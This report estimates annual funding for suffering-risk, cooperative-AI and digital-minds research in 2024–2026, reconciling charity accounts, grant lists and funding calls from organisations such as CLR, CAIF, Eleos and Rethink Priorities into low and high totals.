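Grants from the CLR Fund are small and irregular. The fund paid £31,533 in three grants in 2023, and EAF paid another £63,900 on CLR's recommendation, for a total of about £95,000. An estimate based only on CLR's accounts would leave out EAF's payments, which were two-thirds of the total.

In CLR's annual report for 2024, the trustees describe three grants worth £128,874, but the audited notes give a total of £137,486. The £8,612 difference is unexplained but too small to matter much here. EAF's additional grants came to £9,724.

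The Center on Long-Term Risk lists 46 past grants, some to recipients who asked to remain anonymous. Recent grants paid for a master's degree, an independent researcher's living expenses, and an academic's release from teaching to work on cooperative AI. The last grant could reasonably be counted as cooperative AI spending instead.

The fund held £127,507 at the end of 2024, which gives a rough idea of the scale of its spending in 2025. With that balance, it could have made about as many grants as in 2024 without raising more money.

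### The Center for Reducing Suffering

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) studies s-risks and ethical views that prioritize preventing suffering. It publishes books and essays, runs an introductory fellowship and depends entirely on individual donors. It reported spending £101,866 for 2022 and £110,760 for 2023.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *2024 Financial Report* lists spending of £89,939 from January to October, 99 percent of it on salaries and paid work tests. At the same monthly rate, spending for the full year would have been about £108,000. The report's income figures are unusable because they are identical to those for 2023. The spending and the opening and closing balances imply donations of about £87,000 for the ten months, not the reported £102,550. The spending estimate uses only the report's expense figures, which add up.

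The Center for Reducing Suffering lists reports only up to 2024. The only budget information for 2025 is its statement that its annual budget had historically been around $125,000 and would rise to at least $200,000 in 2026 (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2025). Its 2025 spending was probably between these two figures, since four people joined its team of three towards the end of that year.

When a reader of the announcement asked how seven people could cost so little, a co-founder replied that many of them worked part time, that pay was moderate and that the co-founder needed no regular salary. Expenditure understates the resources going into the work because it excludes unpaid labour. If CRS paid market salaries for the same hours, its budget might be several times larger for the same amount of research.

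CRS estimated in its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) that, in 2026, $100,000 would let it keep its key staff and $200,000 would support the equivalent of three full-time people and a larger fellowship programme.

### Published totals

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of annual global spending on s-risk research. The closest figure is a headcount from 80,000 Hours' *S-risks*, which estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing these risks and names only CLR and CRS as key organisations.

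Converting that headcount into dollars requires a cost per person, which differs widely between the two organisations. CLR spent about $177,000 per staff member in 2024, while CRS's planned budget for 2026 is about $29,000 for each of its seven people. Fifty people would cost $8.9 million at the first rate and $1.4 million at the second. A total of around $3 million falls within that range, but so does almost any plausible total, and "fewer than 50" is only an upper limit. The headcount does rule out a large hidden field, provided that 80,000 Hours knows most of the people who describe their work this way.

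80,000 Hours also knows of fewer high-impact opportunities to work on s-risks than on its top-priority problems. If that is right, spending is low partly because there are few places to spend the money. CLR's experience in 2024 is consistent with this.

No published budget covers independent s-risk researchers as a group, or academics who work on the subject on university time. The sums below include spending on these researchers only where the CLR Fund paid them.

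### Low and high estimates

The low figure for 2024 is the sum of CLR's running costs without the dilapidations charge (£1.82 million), the CLR Fund's audited grants and CRS's ten months of recorded spending. CLR's reserve target of £452,000 for three months, based on its 2024 spending, implies almost the same running costs, at £1.81 million a year. The high figure uses all of CLR's expenditure, including depreciation and dilapidations, and extends CRS's spending to twelve months. It also includes EAF's four grants and the £95,000 of expenses that EAF planned to pay for CLR. EAF may have spent less than planned, since it began to wind itself up that year.

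The high figure for 2025 is the total if CLR spent its whole budget, the CLR Fund gave away its opening balance and CRS had already reached its 2026 budget. The low figure is the total if the fund made no grants, CRS spent $125,000 and CLR repeated its 2024 underspend on staff. That year, CLR spent 28 percent less on staff than the median column of its plan. A repeat is plausible because CLR's research director left in August 2025 and other departures had already reduced its community work.

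| $ thousand | 2024 low | 2024 high | 2025 low | 2025 high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLR, without its fund | 2,328 | 2,957 | 1,664 | 1,974 |
| CLR Fund | 176 | 188 | 0 | 168 |
| Center for Reducing Suffering | 115 | 138 | 125 | 200 |
| **Total** | **2,619** | **3,283** | **1,789** | **2,342** |

Depreciation and dilapidations on CLR's old office account for about three-quarters of the gap between the two 2024 totals. The apparent fall in 2025 is also mostly due to office costs, because CLR planned to spend £569,000 less on them than in 2024.

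The 2025 figures are less reliable than those for 2024, and CLR's accounts could move them outside the range. The figures also include some money from funders in other fields. For example, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute gave CLR grants to study whether certain kinds of training make AI models spiteful. The foundation's share could equally be counted as spending on cooperative AI.

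## Spending on cooperative AI research

Funders paid for roughly $2.2 million to $3.2 million of cooperative AI research in 2024, and probably $2.5 million to $3.6 million in 2025. Most of the money passed through the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), so its audited accounts cover most of the field. The accounts don't reliably show when the research happened, because CAIF normally records all of a multi-year grant as spent in the year it offers the grant.

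### Nine figures for 2024

The figures below come directly from the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2024 accounts or can be derived from them, except the sterling value of the commitment, which comes from the previous year's report. Which figure to use depends on the question.

| Question | Measure | £ million | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much has the main donor promised over four years? | Commitment | 8.95 | 11.4 |
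| How much of that promise was for 2024? | Instalment | – | 3.0 |
| How much came in from all sources? | Income | 2.37 | 3.03 |
| How much cash went out? | Payments (estimate) | 2.01 | 2.57 |
| How much did CAIF spend, counting new grants in full? | Expenditure | 1.73 | 2.21 |
| How much of that was grants? | All grants | 1.03 | 1.31 |
| How much went to universities and other organisations? | Grants to institutions | 0.75 | 0.96 |
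| What did CAIF's own staff, events and administration cost? | Running costs | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| How much did applicants to the open call win? | New awards | 0.66 | 0.84 |

The payments figure is an estimate from the cash flow statement. CAIF took in £2.37 million and its bank balance rose by £0.36 million, so it must have paid out about £2.01 million. The running costs figure excludes a £39,000 currency gain that slightly lowered reported expenditure.

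CAIF publicises the smallest figure. *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025) summarises the year's grantmaking as £657,000 of new grants. This excludes £278,000 for doctoral fellowships and smaller sums for training programmes, which together make up more than a third of the grants in the accounts.

The £1.03 million of grants in the accounts is mostly the full value of awards rather than cash paid during the year, although the notes call the grants "disbursals". The University of Michigan's entry for 2024 is £276,001, or about $353,000 at the year's average exchange rate. CAIF's list of grants shows one award to Michigan that began that year, worth $347,424 and running until 2026. The 2024 accounts therefore include the cost of three years of research.

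### The 2021 pledge

The EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* entry, which uses Macroscopic Ventures' former name, gives a much larger number, a $15 million commitment to the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) in May 2021. CAIF's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* puts a four-year commitment from the same donor at £8.95 million, and the next year's report puts it at $11.4 million. The two reports almost certainly describe the same commitment, since £8.95 million is about $11.4 million at $1.27 per pound.

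The four-year commitment may also be what remained of the 2021 pledge. CAIF recorded about $3.0 million of income in 2022, which would leave $12.0 million of the original $15 million. The trustees don't confirm this, but adding $15 million to $11.4 million probably counts most of the money twice.

The pledge averages $3 million a year over five years. That is close to the instalments CAIF received but more than it spent in any year up to 2024. It spent a total of $5.2 million from 2022 to 2024, about a third of the pledge.

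### Why expenditure swings

CAIF's expenditure was £92,000 in 2022, £2.35 million in 2023 and £1.73 million in 2024. The research it paid for grew much more steadily. The last row of the table below combines running costs with the grants on CAIF's published lists, with each grant divided equally among the calendar years it covers.

| $ million | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3.00 | 2.45 | 3.03 |
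| Expenditure | 0.11 | 2.92 | 2.21 |
| Grants within expenditure | 0 | 2.25 | 1.31 |
| Payments (estimate) | – | 1.01 | 2.57 |
| Grants spread over their terms, plus running costs | 0.28 | 1.07 | 2.22 |

The Charity Commission's *Financial history* shows no grants to institutions for 2022, although laboratories at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford were already working under grants that CAIF dates to 2021. The 2022 income figure is also misleading, because CAIF had not received most of the money by the end of the year. It had £0.2 million in the bank then, and in 2023 it collected about £2.2 million of what it was owed.

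In 2023 CAIF approved £1.81 million of grants and counted the full amount as that year's expenditure, although several of the projects started in 2024. It paid out about £0.81 million in cash. At the end of the year it owed £1.54 million, presumably mostly for grants it had awarded but not yet paid. It paid more of these grants in 2024, so its cash payments more than doubled while its expenditure fell by a quarter.

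When the grants are spread across years, spending roughly doubles in 2024. In the expenditure figures alone, the field seems to appear suddenly in 2023 and then shrink. The two totals for 2024 are almost the same, but only by coincidence, because they include different grants.

### Rebuilding the spread figures

The lists come from two pages by the Cooperative AI Foundation, one last updated in December 2024 and the other in July 2025. The table leaves out two grants that ended before 2024. It converts euros at about $1.08 and Swedish kronor at about $0.10.

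| Recipient and subject | Award | Years | 2024 share ($ thousand) | 2025 share ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon, foundations of cooperation | $500,000 | 2021–25 | 100 | 100 |
| MIT, contest for cooperative agents | $134,175 | 2023–24 | 67 | – |
| Cornell, recognising intentions | $123,682 | 2023–25 | 41 | 41 |
| Bonn, how groups learn to cooperate | €172,000 | 2023–25 | 62 | 62 |
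| Washington and Berkeley, negotiation by language models | $450,000 | 2023–25 | 150 | 150 |
| Harvard, commitment by a leading agent | $140,000 | 2024 | 140 | – |
| Harvard, combining people's preferences | $233,264 | 2024–25 | 117 | 117 |
| Stanford, judging help and hindrance | $500,000 | 2024–25 | 250 | 250 |
| New York University, adapting to new teams | $150,974 | 2024–25 | 75 | 75 |
| Michigan, measuring cooperativeness | $347,424 | 2024–26 | 116 | 116 |
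| Washington, how norms emerge | $293,574 | 2024–26 | 98 | 98 |
| Harvard, humanitarian negotiation | $213,707 | 2024–27 | 53 | 53 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, spite and similar goals | £74,344 | 2025–26 | – | 49 |
| Uppsala, coercion by AI systems | SEK 639,830 | 2025–26 | – | 32 |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, risks to peace | SEK 373,000 | 2025 | – | 37 |
| **Total** | | | **1,269** | **1,180** |

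Equal shares are crude because a project that began in December 2024 gets as much for that year as one that began in January, so the 2024 column is probably somewhat too high. On the other hand, the lists omit the doctoral fellowships and the small grants to training programmes. The 2025 column is incomplete because CAIF had made four more grants that year but had not yet published them.

### What is known about 2025

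*Cooperative AI Foundation*, a company-data page, gives the date CAIF filed its 2025 accounts but no amounts, and the Charity Commission's figures run only to 2024. Until the 2025 figures are available, an estimate has to rely on the donor's commitment, the grant lists and the previous year's costs.

The commitment gives a rough idea of income. If its four years began in 2023, the first two instalments accounted for about $5.4 million of the $11.4 million, leaving about $3.0 million for each of 2025 and 2026. If they began in 2022, about $3.0 million is also left for 2025.

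Spending could have been lower, at about $2.53 million. That total includes $1.18 million in spread grants, $0.98 million in running costs if they stayed at the 2024 level (converted at the 2025 exchange rate), and $0.37 million in fellowships. The fellowships (£278,000) were charged to 2024 but belong mostly in 2025, because applications closed only in mid-October 2024. However, CAIF's running costs probably rose in 2025, because it planned to hire two research analysts and a communications officer that year.

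### Carnegie Mellon and other laboratories

The largest known sum outside CAIF went to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University, which Vincent Conitzer leads. The lab studies the decision theory and game theory that would help advanced AI agents cooperate. According to the EA Forum entry, Macroscopic committed $3 million to the university in September 2021 to help establish the lab. CAIF lists its own grant to the lab as $500,000.

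The two sums may overlap, since CAIF's money also comes mainly from Macroscopic. The lab was promised $3.5 million if they are separate, or $3 million if the larger commitment includes CAIF's grant. The timetable for the $3 million is also unclear. It would come to $0.6 million a year over the five calendar years of CAIF's grant, or $0.3 million a year over ten years.

CAIF's accounts don't show when it charged its share. The listed grants that seem to belong to 2023 add up to about $1.8 million, nearly $0.5 million less than the accounts show for that year. The Carnegie Mellon grant almost exactly matches the difference, so CAIF may have charged it in 2023, two years after the work began.

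Other laboratories receive grants for particular projects or people, so counting their whole budgets would overstate spending on cooperative AI. CAIF gave Oxford's Foerster Lab for AI Research £166,370 for 2021 to 2023, which paid for its first postdoctoral researcher. The lab works on multi-agent machine learning in general, and much of that work would continue without any interest in cooperative AI as a cause. For the MIT contest, counting only the grant would understate spending, because Google DeepMind helped create the contest and no grant figure includes its staff's time.

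### The 2026 call on multi-agent safety

Larger funders entered the field in June 2026. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a call for proposals worth up to $10 million, jointly with Schmidt Sciences, CAIF and the British agency ARIA, and with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. The call covers dangers from interactions among many AI agents deployed by different people or firms. For example, researchers might build a simulated marketplace and test whether its agents collude. Not everyone would class all such work as cooperative AI.

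Under the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, applicants could request up to $300,000 for an exploratory project or $300,000 to $1 million for a larger one. Projects last one or two years, and companies can take part but can't lead them. At the maximum award sizes, $10 million would fund ten larger projects or 33 exploratory ones.

Applications closed in early August, with decisions due in autumn. By 1 November the funders had announced no awards, according to Manifund. A total for 2026 could therefore include $10 million if it counts commitments, but none of that money if it counts only awards named by that date. The funders may also award less than the full $10 million. If they awarded all of it for two-year projects, it would add $5 million a year, more than twice CAIF's combined grants and running costs in 2024. Most of the work would take place in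 2027 and 2028.

Schmidt Sciences and CAIF could record identical awards from this call differently. Schmidt Sciences funds multi-year projects through successive one-year gifts, with later gifts depending on progress, so it might record a two-year, $1 million award as $500,000 at first. CAIF would normally record the full $1 million as an expense at once, unless it attached conditions to the offer.

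Schmidt Sciences also limits indirect costs, such as buildings and administration, to 10 percent of a project. If a university's overheads are higher, it has to cover the difference, so the award is less than the full cost of the research.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* gives only the partners' joint total. Adding the full amount to each partner's other spending would risk double counting. Schmidt Sciences' share, for instance, is probably part of the $20 million that Manifund expects it to give to AI safety in 2026. ARIA also runs its own programme, Scaling Trust, on secure agreements between AI agents, with a separate list of *Funded projects*. A broad count might include that programme, but the 2024 and 2025 totals below do not.

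### A shortage of money or of projects?

CAIF funded only three of some 350 applications in 2024, but it was not short of money. Its reserves at the end of the year would have covered about nineteen months of expenditure at the 2024 rate. It held £3.96 million in cash, and £2.72 million remained after subtracting everything it already owed, including unpaid grants.

In its 2023 report, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) expected to commit up to £1.57 million to research in 2024 if it received enough good proposals. It recorded £1.03 million in research expenditure that year, about two-thirds of that amount. An extra donation to CAIF in 2024 would probably have gone into reserves.

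The field probably hadn't run out of worthwhile projects, since only a year earlier CAIF had awarded nearly twice its $1.18 million target for new grants. However, that first large round may have used up some good proposals that had been waiting for a funder.

Part of the problem seems to have been the call for proposals itself. CAIF responded by describing its scope more precisely, asking only the best applicants for full proposals, and opening a separate track for early-career researchers. By July 2025 it had made at least seven grants that year, including four it had not yet published. This is only weak evidence that a better call attracts more fundable work, because one or two of the seven may have been 2024 applications that CAIF had sent back for revision, and the three with published amounts were much smaller than the 2024 awards.

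Extra funding may matter more to the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) now. Its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* no longer offers tuition or living stipends, only $7,000 a year for conferences and computing plus some minor benefits. Extensions depend on how much funding CAIF allocates to the programme. CAIF may be expecting less income, particularly if Macroscopic's four-year commitment ends in 2026, or it may prefer to spend the money on something else. A donor deciding today would need to know which explanation is right, and it can't be determined from the 2024 reserves.

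### Low and high estimates

The low figures include only CAIF's running costs and the grants spread over their terms, with the fellowships added in 2025. They leave out Macroscopic's $3 million for Carnegie Mellon because its payment dates are unknown. The high figures include that money, spread over 2021 to 2025 and counted separately from CAIF's grant to the lab. For CAIF itself, the high figure for 2024 is its estimated cash payments, and the high figure for 2025 assumes it spent all of its expected $3.0 million instalment.

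| $ million | 2024 low | 2024 high | 2025 low | 2025 high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation | 2.22 | 2.57 | 2.53 | 3.00 |
| Carnegie Mellon, direct from Macroscopic | – | 0.60 | – | 0.60 |
| **Total** | **2.22** | **3.17** | **2.53** | **3.60** |

The Carnegie Mellon money accounts for more than half of the gap between the low and high estimates in both years, so a payment schedule from the university or the donor would narrow the range more than CAIF's 2025 accounts will. CAIF could have spent more than $3.0 million in 2025 by drawing on its reserves. The 2025 totals for cooperative AI and suffering-risk research may both include about $49,000 of CAIF's grant to the Center on Long-Term Risk, so anyone combining them should subtract that amount.

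## Spending on digital-minds research

Published figures account for about $0.3 million of spending on digital-minds research in 2024 and between $0.6 million and $1.8 million in 2025. Actual spending was higher, because these figures cover only two organisations, Eleos AI and Rethink Priorities. A rough upper estimate based on staff numbers is $4.5 million for 2024 and $6.3 million for 2025.

### The baseline in early 2024

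The usual starting point is 80,000 Hours' *Understanding the moral status of digital minds*, a guide for people choosing a career. As of early 2024, 80,000 Hours knew of perhaps a few dozen people focusing on the most important questions, and of little dedicated funding, though it gave no dollar figure. In a note to the guide, it excludes from this count the many philosophers and other scholars who study consciousness but not the questions most relevant to decisions about AI systems.

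The guide adds that the field had few major funders, if any, partly because it was new and partly because it concerned nonhuman interests. Without steady funding, people find it hard to start organisations or commit to long research programmes.

The baseline soon went out of date. The philosopher Robert Long founded Eleos AI, which launched in October 2024 and received $762,000 in donations that year. By 2025 the field also had its own joint funding call.

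### The Digital Sentience Consortium

The grantmakers Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund formed the Digital Sentience Consortium in 2025. The Digital Minds Newsletter describes the consortium's funding call as the first large-scale one specifically for work on AI consciousness, sentience and moral status.

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* offered to fund applied work through new organisations, new programmes at existing ones and academic projects. Longview's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience* were mainly for people with doctorates in technical subjects, though exceptional legal scholars and social scientists could also apply. Possible topics included testing whether AI models can reliably report on their own internal states. Longview's *Career Transition Fellowships on Digital Sentience* were for people who wanted to move into the field.

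The research fellowship terms give rates of pay but not the overall budget or the number of places. Manifund's 2025 totals for Longview and Macroscopic combine digital minds with other causes, so they don't show how much was spent on digital minds alone.

Adding up the Consortium's awards could still count some money twice, because Macroscopic also funds the field directly. The grant directory Granted AI lists Eleos AI, Rethink Priorities and two New York University centres among Macroscopic's past recipients, but gives no amounts. An organisation could have received money from Macroscopic both directly and through the Consortium, and a compiler would need the individual grants to tell the two apart.

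The Navigation Fund has since transferred its digital-minds work to the Astera Institute, a research nonprofit. A database that lists the fund in 2025 and Astera in 2026 could make it look as if one donor had left and another had arrived. If Astera has taken over payments that The Navigation Fund had promised, counting them as new commitments would inflate the total.

### Spreading fellowships and endowments over time

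Consortium research fellowships last one or two years. A fellow paid directly receives $80,000 to $125,000 at the start of each year, but must show that they still meet the requirements before receiving the second year's money. A university that hosts a fellow receives $55,000 to $100,000 a year for the fellow's salary, a research budget equal to 10 percent of that salary, and the cost of standard employee benefits. Counting only the salaries would understate what the funders pay.

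The next table applies the highest direct rate to a two-year fellowship. The start date of 1 October 2025 is an assumption.

| $ thousand | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total value, counted when announced | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Stipend paid | 125 | 125 | 0 |
| Research time the stipend pays for | 31 | 125 | 94 |

The fellowships' announced value is eight times the value of the research done under them in 2025. On the same timetable, every $1 million in two-year fellowships adds $125,000 to spending in 2025, $500,000 in 2026 and $375,000 in 2027, so even a $10 million round would have added only $1.25 million in 2025. Total spending would be lower if some fellows left after a year.

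An endowment has to be spread over a much longer period because the recipient invests the gift and normally spends only a small part of the fund each year. At a payout of 4 percent, a $1 million endowment supports $40,000 of research a year, so counting the whole gift as one year's spending would overstate annual spending by a factor of 25.

Totals for long programmes can also be misleading. According to the Digital Minds Newsletter, Astera plans to spend more than $600 million over a decade on neuroscience, including research on how the brain produces conscious experience. That averages more than $60 million a year, but it is for research on brains, not on whether AI systems are conscious.

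### Eleos AI

An estimate for Eleos AI's first year depends heavily on whether it counts income or spending. The organisation's 2024 tax return, reproduced by the nonprofit-data site Siviq, lists income of $762,250 and expenses of $299,995. The remaining $462,255 was available for 2025 or later, so adding the 2024 donations to the organisation's 2025 spending would probably count some of the money twice.

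About 84 percent of Eleos's spending went to pay, payroll taxes and benefits. The rest included $19,943 for outside management services, $11,023 for shared office space and $6,709 for travel. The organization was new that year, so these figures probably cover less than twelve months of normal operation. If so, the same team would have cost more in 2025 even without new hires.

Automated collection of figures from the return could also double-count donations. In the section that tests whether the public supports a charity, Eleos entered the same $762,000 both as gifts and as receipts from activities such as admissions, which makes the total there $1,524,000, twice what donors gave. Another part of the return lists no employees, although Eleos reported $224,897 in wages, so the return can't be used to work out a cost per person.

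Long signed the 2024 return in November 2025, more than ten months after the year ended. Eleos's opening balance for 2025 gives some idea of what it could spend that year, but new donations could have raised that amount considerably. During 2025, Eleos carried out an external welfare assessment of one of Anthropic's models and held its conference.

### Rethink Priorities

Rethink Priorities studies several causes, including global health and animal welfare. Its Worldview Investigations team does most of the organisation's work on AI consciousness. The team's estimated expenses for 2025 were $825,000, according to the organisation's fundraising post on the EA Forum. Only part of that amount was for digital minds.

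The team lists six main achievements for 2025. Two are clearly about digital minds: a model for assessing whether AI systems have traits associated with consciousness, and a report estimating how many digital minds could exist by 2050. A third, technical AI research with fellows from another organisation, may also belong to the field. The other three are about choosing between causes and building social movements. If the projects cost about the same, the team spent between a third and a half of its total, or $275,000 to $412,500, on digital minds. This estimate is crude because the projects may have differed greatly in cost.

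The team's expenses also exclude its share of central costs such as finance and human resources. Rethink Priorities expected to spend $1.915 million on core operations in 2025 and $3.835 million on its research departments. Dividing the central costs in proportion to departmental spending adds about 50 percent to each department's spending and raises the upper figure for digital minds to about $618,000.

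Donors' records would give a different estimate. Rethink Priorities paid for its early work on digital consciousness with unrestricted donations, so a search for grants labelled "digital minds" would miss that money. A search for grants to the Worldview team would also count money for its other work. For example, Longterm Wiki's *General support of Worldview Investigation Team* lists a $166,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, equal to a fifth of the team's estimated expenses that year. Adding the grant to those expenses would double-count whatever part of it the team spent in 2025.

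The organisation's funding requests for 2026 are even easier to misread because they cover more than digital minds. The Worldview team said it could use up to $2 million in additional funding across all its subjects. Its examples include $825,000 for comparing causes, coincidentally the same as the team's total expenses for 2025, and $130,000 for a project on how society and the law should respond to digital consciousness. A different department wanted $50,000 to $200,000 for surveys on how to understand and communicate about digital minds.

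### Universities and smaller organisations

New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy worked with Eleos on the 2024 report *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, so some of its spending belongs in that year's total. The centre studies both animals and AI systems, and in early 2026 it was hiring a full-time researcher and a part-time scholar to work on both, according to Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*. Even with the centre's full budget, a compiler would have to estimate the share for digital minds from how the centre divides its time.

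Some spending on the centre's annual summit may also be counted twice. Longview pays for its 2026 fellows to attend, so money it records as fellowship support could go to the centre and be counted again in the summit's costs.

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation known for surveys of public attitudes to AI, works on both animals and digital minds. In undated EA Forum comments, a staff member posting as ali 1 called digital minds the institute's research focus. They also said they had found it hard to raise money for work that falls between two causes, because neither longtermist donors (those most concerned with the far future) nor animal advocates regard its approach as well established.

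Cambridge Digital Minds, which Lucius Caviola founded at the university's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, launched in early 2026, so its budget adds little or nothing to spending in earlier years. Cambridge academics may already have been working on the subject, but university accounts don't list such work separately. They also don't separate out the work of the philosophers at the London School of Economics and Oxford's Global Priorities Institute whom 80,000 Hours recommends contacting.

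Events receive smaller sums. Longterm Wiki's *AI Animals and Digital Minds 2025* lists $17,000 given through Manifund for a conference, with animal welfare among its labels. Counting the whole amount as spending on digital minds would barely change the total.

### Is money the bottleneck?

Longview Philanthropy considers the small number of people working on digital minds the main bottleneck. In its *Request for Proposals* for 2026, it also judges that research on which features indicate sentience, and how far AI systems have them, should be at least ten times larger. This is a funder's view of what the field needs, and it doesn't show that existing organisations could use ten times as much money well.

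Some of those organisations say they are short of money. The Sentience Institute's commenter acknowledged that the institute received "quite a bit of funding" but wrote that every hiring round attracted very strong applicants it would have liked to hire. Rethink Priorities thought its Worldview team was short of capacity and could grow with more donations.

These accounts are compatible, since a field can have few researchers because it has few paid posts. Longview is trying to increase the number of researchers by paying salaries. It asks applicants what they would do without a fellowship. If most fellows would have studied digital minds anyway, the fellowships will add less research than their cost suggests. Eleos's large unspent balance in 2024 is weak evidence for either account, since a new organisation needs time to hire and may want reserves before offering jobs.

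### Comparison with a published estimate

In 2026, Birnbaum guessed that funding was "in the low millions", with fewer than 50 people working full-time. The guess was a broad impression, not a sum of grants or budgets.

The two parts of the guess can be checked against each other using the Consortium's pay rates. Fifty people would cost $4 million a year at $80,000 each, the lowest direct stipend, and $6.25 million at $125,000 each. "Low millions" therefore fits best if the number of full-time workers is well below 50 or if other employers pay many of them. For example, 25 people at $100,000 each would cost $2.5 million.

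Eleos and Rethink Priorities account for $0.6 million to $1.8 million of spending in 2025, and the university centres and other groups could easily bring the total into Birnbaum's range. Birnbaum's guess is harder to test using funders' figures without the Consortium's total. A large funding round wouldn't necessarily contradict it, since most of the money would pay for work after 2025.

### Low and high estimates

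The low figure for 2024 includes only what Eleos spent. The low figure for 2025 assumes that Eleos spent the same amount and that a third of the Worldview team's expenses, excluding central costs, went to digital minds. Both are minimums because they include nothing for New York University, the Sentience Institute or independent researchers.

The high figure for Eleos in 2024 is its actual spending. The 2025 figure assumes that Eleos raised as much as in 2024 and spent all of it, along with its opening balance. The high figure for Rethink Priorities is $618,000 in each year, half the 2025 cost of its Worldview team including central costs. This may be too high for 2024, when Rethink Priorities was still seeking support for its digital consciousness project.

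The last row is the difference between these sums and a total based on staff numbers. That total assumes 36 people for 2024, based on "a few dozen", and 50 for 2025, which is Birnbaum's limit. It assumes a cost of $125,000 per person, the highest stipend in the 2025 call. The total could be too low because some researchers cost more and it excludes most office and event costs. It could also be too high because it counts everyone as full time, although 80,000 Hours noted that some people combined this work with other subjects.

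| $ thousand | 2024 low | 2024 high | 2025 low | 2025 high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleos AI | 300 | 300 | 300 | 1,225 |
| Rethink Priorities, digital minds only | – | 618 | 275 | 618 |
| Other organisations and researchers | – | 3,582 | – | 4,407 |
| **Total** | **300** | **4,500** | **575** | **6,250** |

Most of both high totals comes from the row for other organisations and researchers, which is not based on any financial accounts. Budgets for the New York University centre and the Sentience Institute would therefore improve the estimate more than a precise 2025 figure for Eleos. The high totals are also poor measures of philanthropic funding because they include some university salaries that no donor pays. The low totals nearly double between the two years only because the first year's total omits Rethink Priorities.

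### What is known about 2026

Longview ran another call in 2026, which closed on 24 July. It expected typical grants for applied work to start at between $50,000 and $2 million, so ten grants could cost from $0.5 million to $20 million. A single $2 million grant would exceed the high estimate of what Eleos and Rethink Priorities together spent on digital minds in 2025.

The highest fellowship rates rose 20 percent from 2025, to $120,000 for a university salary and $150,000 for a direct stipend, while the lowest rates are unchanged. If Longview pays more fellows at the top rates, spending could rise even if the number of researchers does not. Much of the money will pay for work after 2026, because fellowships can last two years and applicants may still be finishing doctorates in 2027.

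Existing organisations have also been growing. Eleos hired a chief scientist early in the year and later advertised for another researcher (*Research Scientist*). Rethink Priorities published its Digital Consciousness Model, which assesses AI systems against more than 200 indicators drawn from 13 theories of consciousness. Its new AI Cognition Initiative combines such work with research on how willing AI systems are to take risks, so counting the initiative's whole budget would overstate spending on digital minds.

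Newer projects add costs that didn't exist in 2025. Cameron Berg founded Reciprocal Research, a nonprofit that studies AI consciousness empirically. *Apply for the Digital Minds Fellowship* describes a fully funded, week-long programme that Cambridge Digital Minds planned for 15 people in August. Counting the participants in such a short course as 15 researchers would greatly overstate the work.

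The largest change in spending could come from Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Coefficient Giving's grants. At the end of 2025, the Digital Minds Newsletter reported that Good Ventures appeared open to supporting digital-minds work that Coefficient Giving recommended. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI in 2026. If 1 percent of that went to digital minds, the new commitments would total at least $10 million, more than the high estimate of the whole field's spending in 2025.

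## How classification changes the figures

The estimate for suffering-risk research in 2025 falls from about $2 million to about $0.5 million if a compiler sorts the Center on Long-Term Risk's projects by subject instead of counting all of the charity's work. Such choices especially affect estimates for small research agendas, because one charity or donor often accounts for most of the total.

### Four sorting rules

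A compiler can assign money to an agenda in four ways:

- By the funder's label: a grant counts if the funder files it under the agenda's name.
- By the recipient's mission: everything an organisation spends counts if the agenda is its main stated purpose.
- By the project's content: the money counts if the research question belongs to the agenda, whoever pays for the work or does it.
- By the researcher's motive: the money counts if the researchers chose the project in order to advance the agenda.

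A narrow count includes only work whose stated purpose is to advance the agenda, which a compiler identifies from labels, missions or stated motives. A broad count also includes work that serves the agenda under another name, which the compiler can find only by examining its content.

Labels are the easiest to collect, but they depend on the funder's vocabulary. In a 2026 job advertisement, Macroscopic lists its causes as artificial intelligence (governance, policy, welfare and cooperative AI), societal risks from fanatical ideologies and malevolent people, and animal welfare. The list omits suffering risk, so a count based on these labels would show no Macroscopic spending on suffering-risk research, even though CLR names Macroscopic as a donor.

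Classifying spending by the content of the research is in principle the best rule for judging neglectedness, because an experiment that makes a problem easier to solve does so regardless of why it was run. But this requires knowing the cost of each project, which few organisations publish, so most estimates use the recipient's mission instead. The table applies each rule to five difficult cases.

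| Case | Funder's label | Recipient's mission | Project's content | Researcher's motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLR's work on model personas | Cooperative AI for one related grant | Suffering risk | Mostly ordinary alignment | Suffering risk |
| CLR's work on safe Pareto improvements | Often none | Suffering risk | Cooperative AI | Suffering risk |
| General multi-agent safety | Multi-agent safety | Usually none of the three | Partly cooperative AI | Mixed |
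| Academic consciousness science | Usually none of the three | None of the three | Partly digital minds | Mostly curiosity about minds in general |
| Unrestricted grant to CLR | None | Suffering risk | Depends on how CLR spends it | Suffering risk |

### Model personas and safe Pareto improvements

In a 2026 update, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) divides its research into two streams, one of which studies model personas, the characters and personality traits that a language model shows in its answers. That stream's recent papers are about getting a model to learn some traits from its training data without picking up others. CLR also supervised 15 trainees on three projects, including one on inoculation prompting, in which the trainer explicitly asks for an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it unasked.

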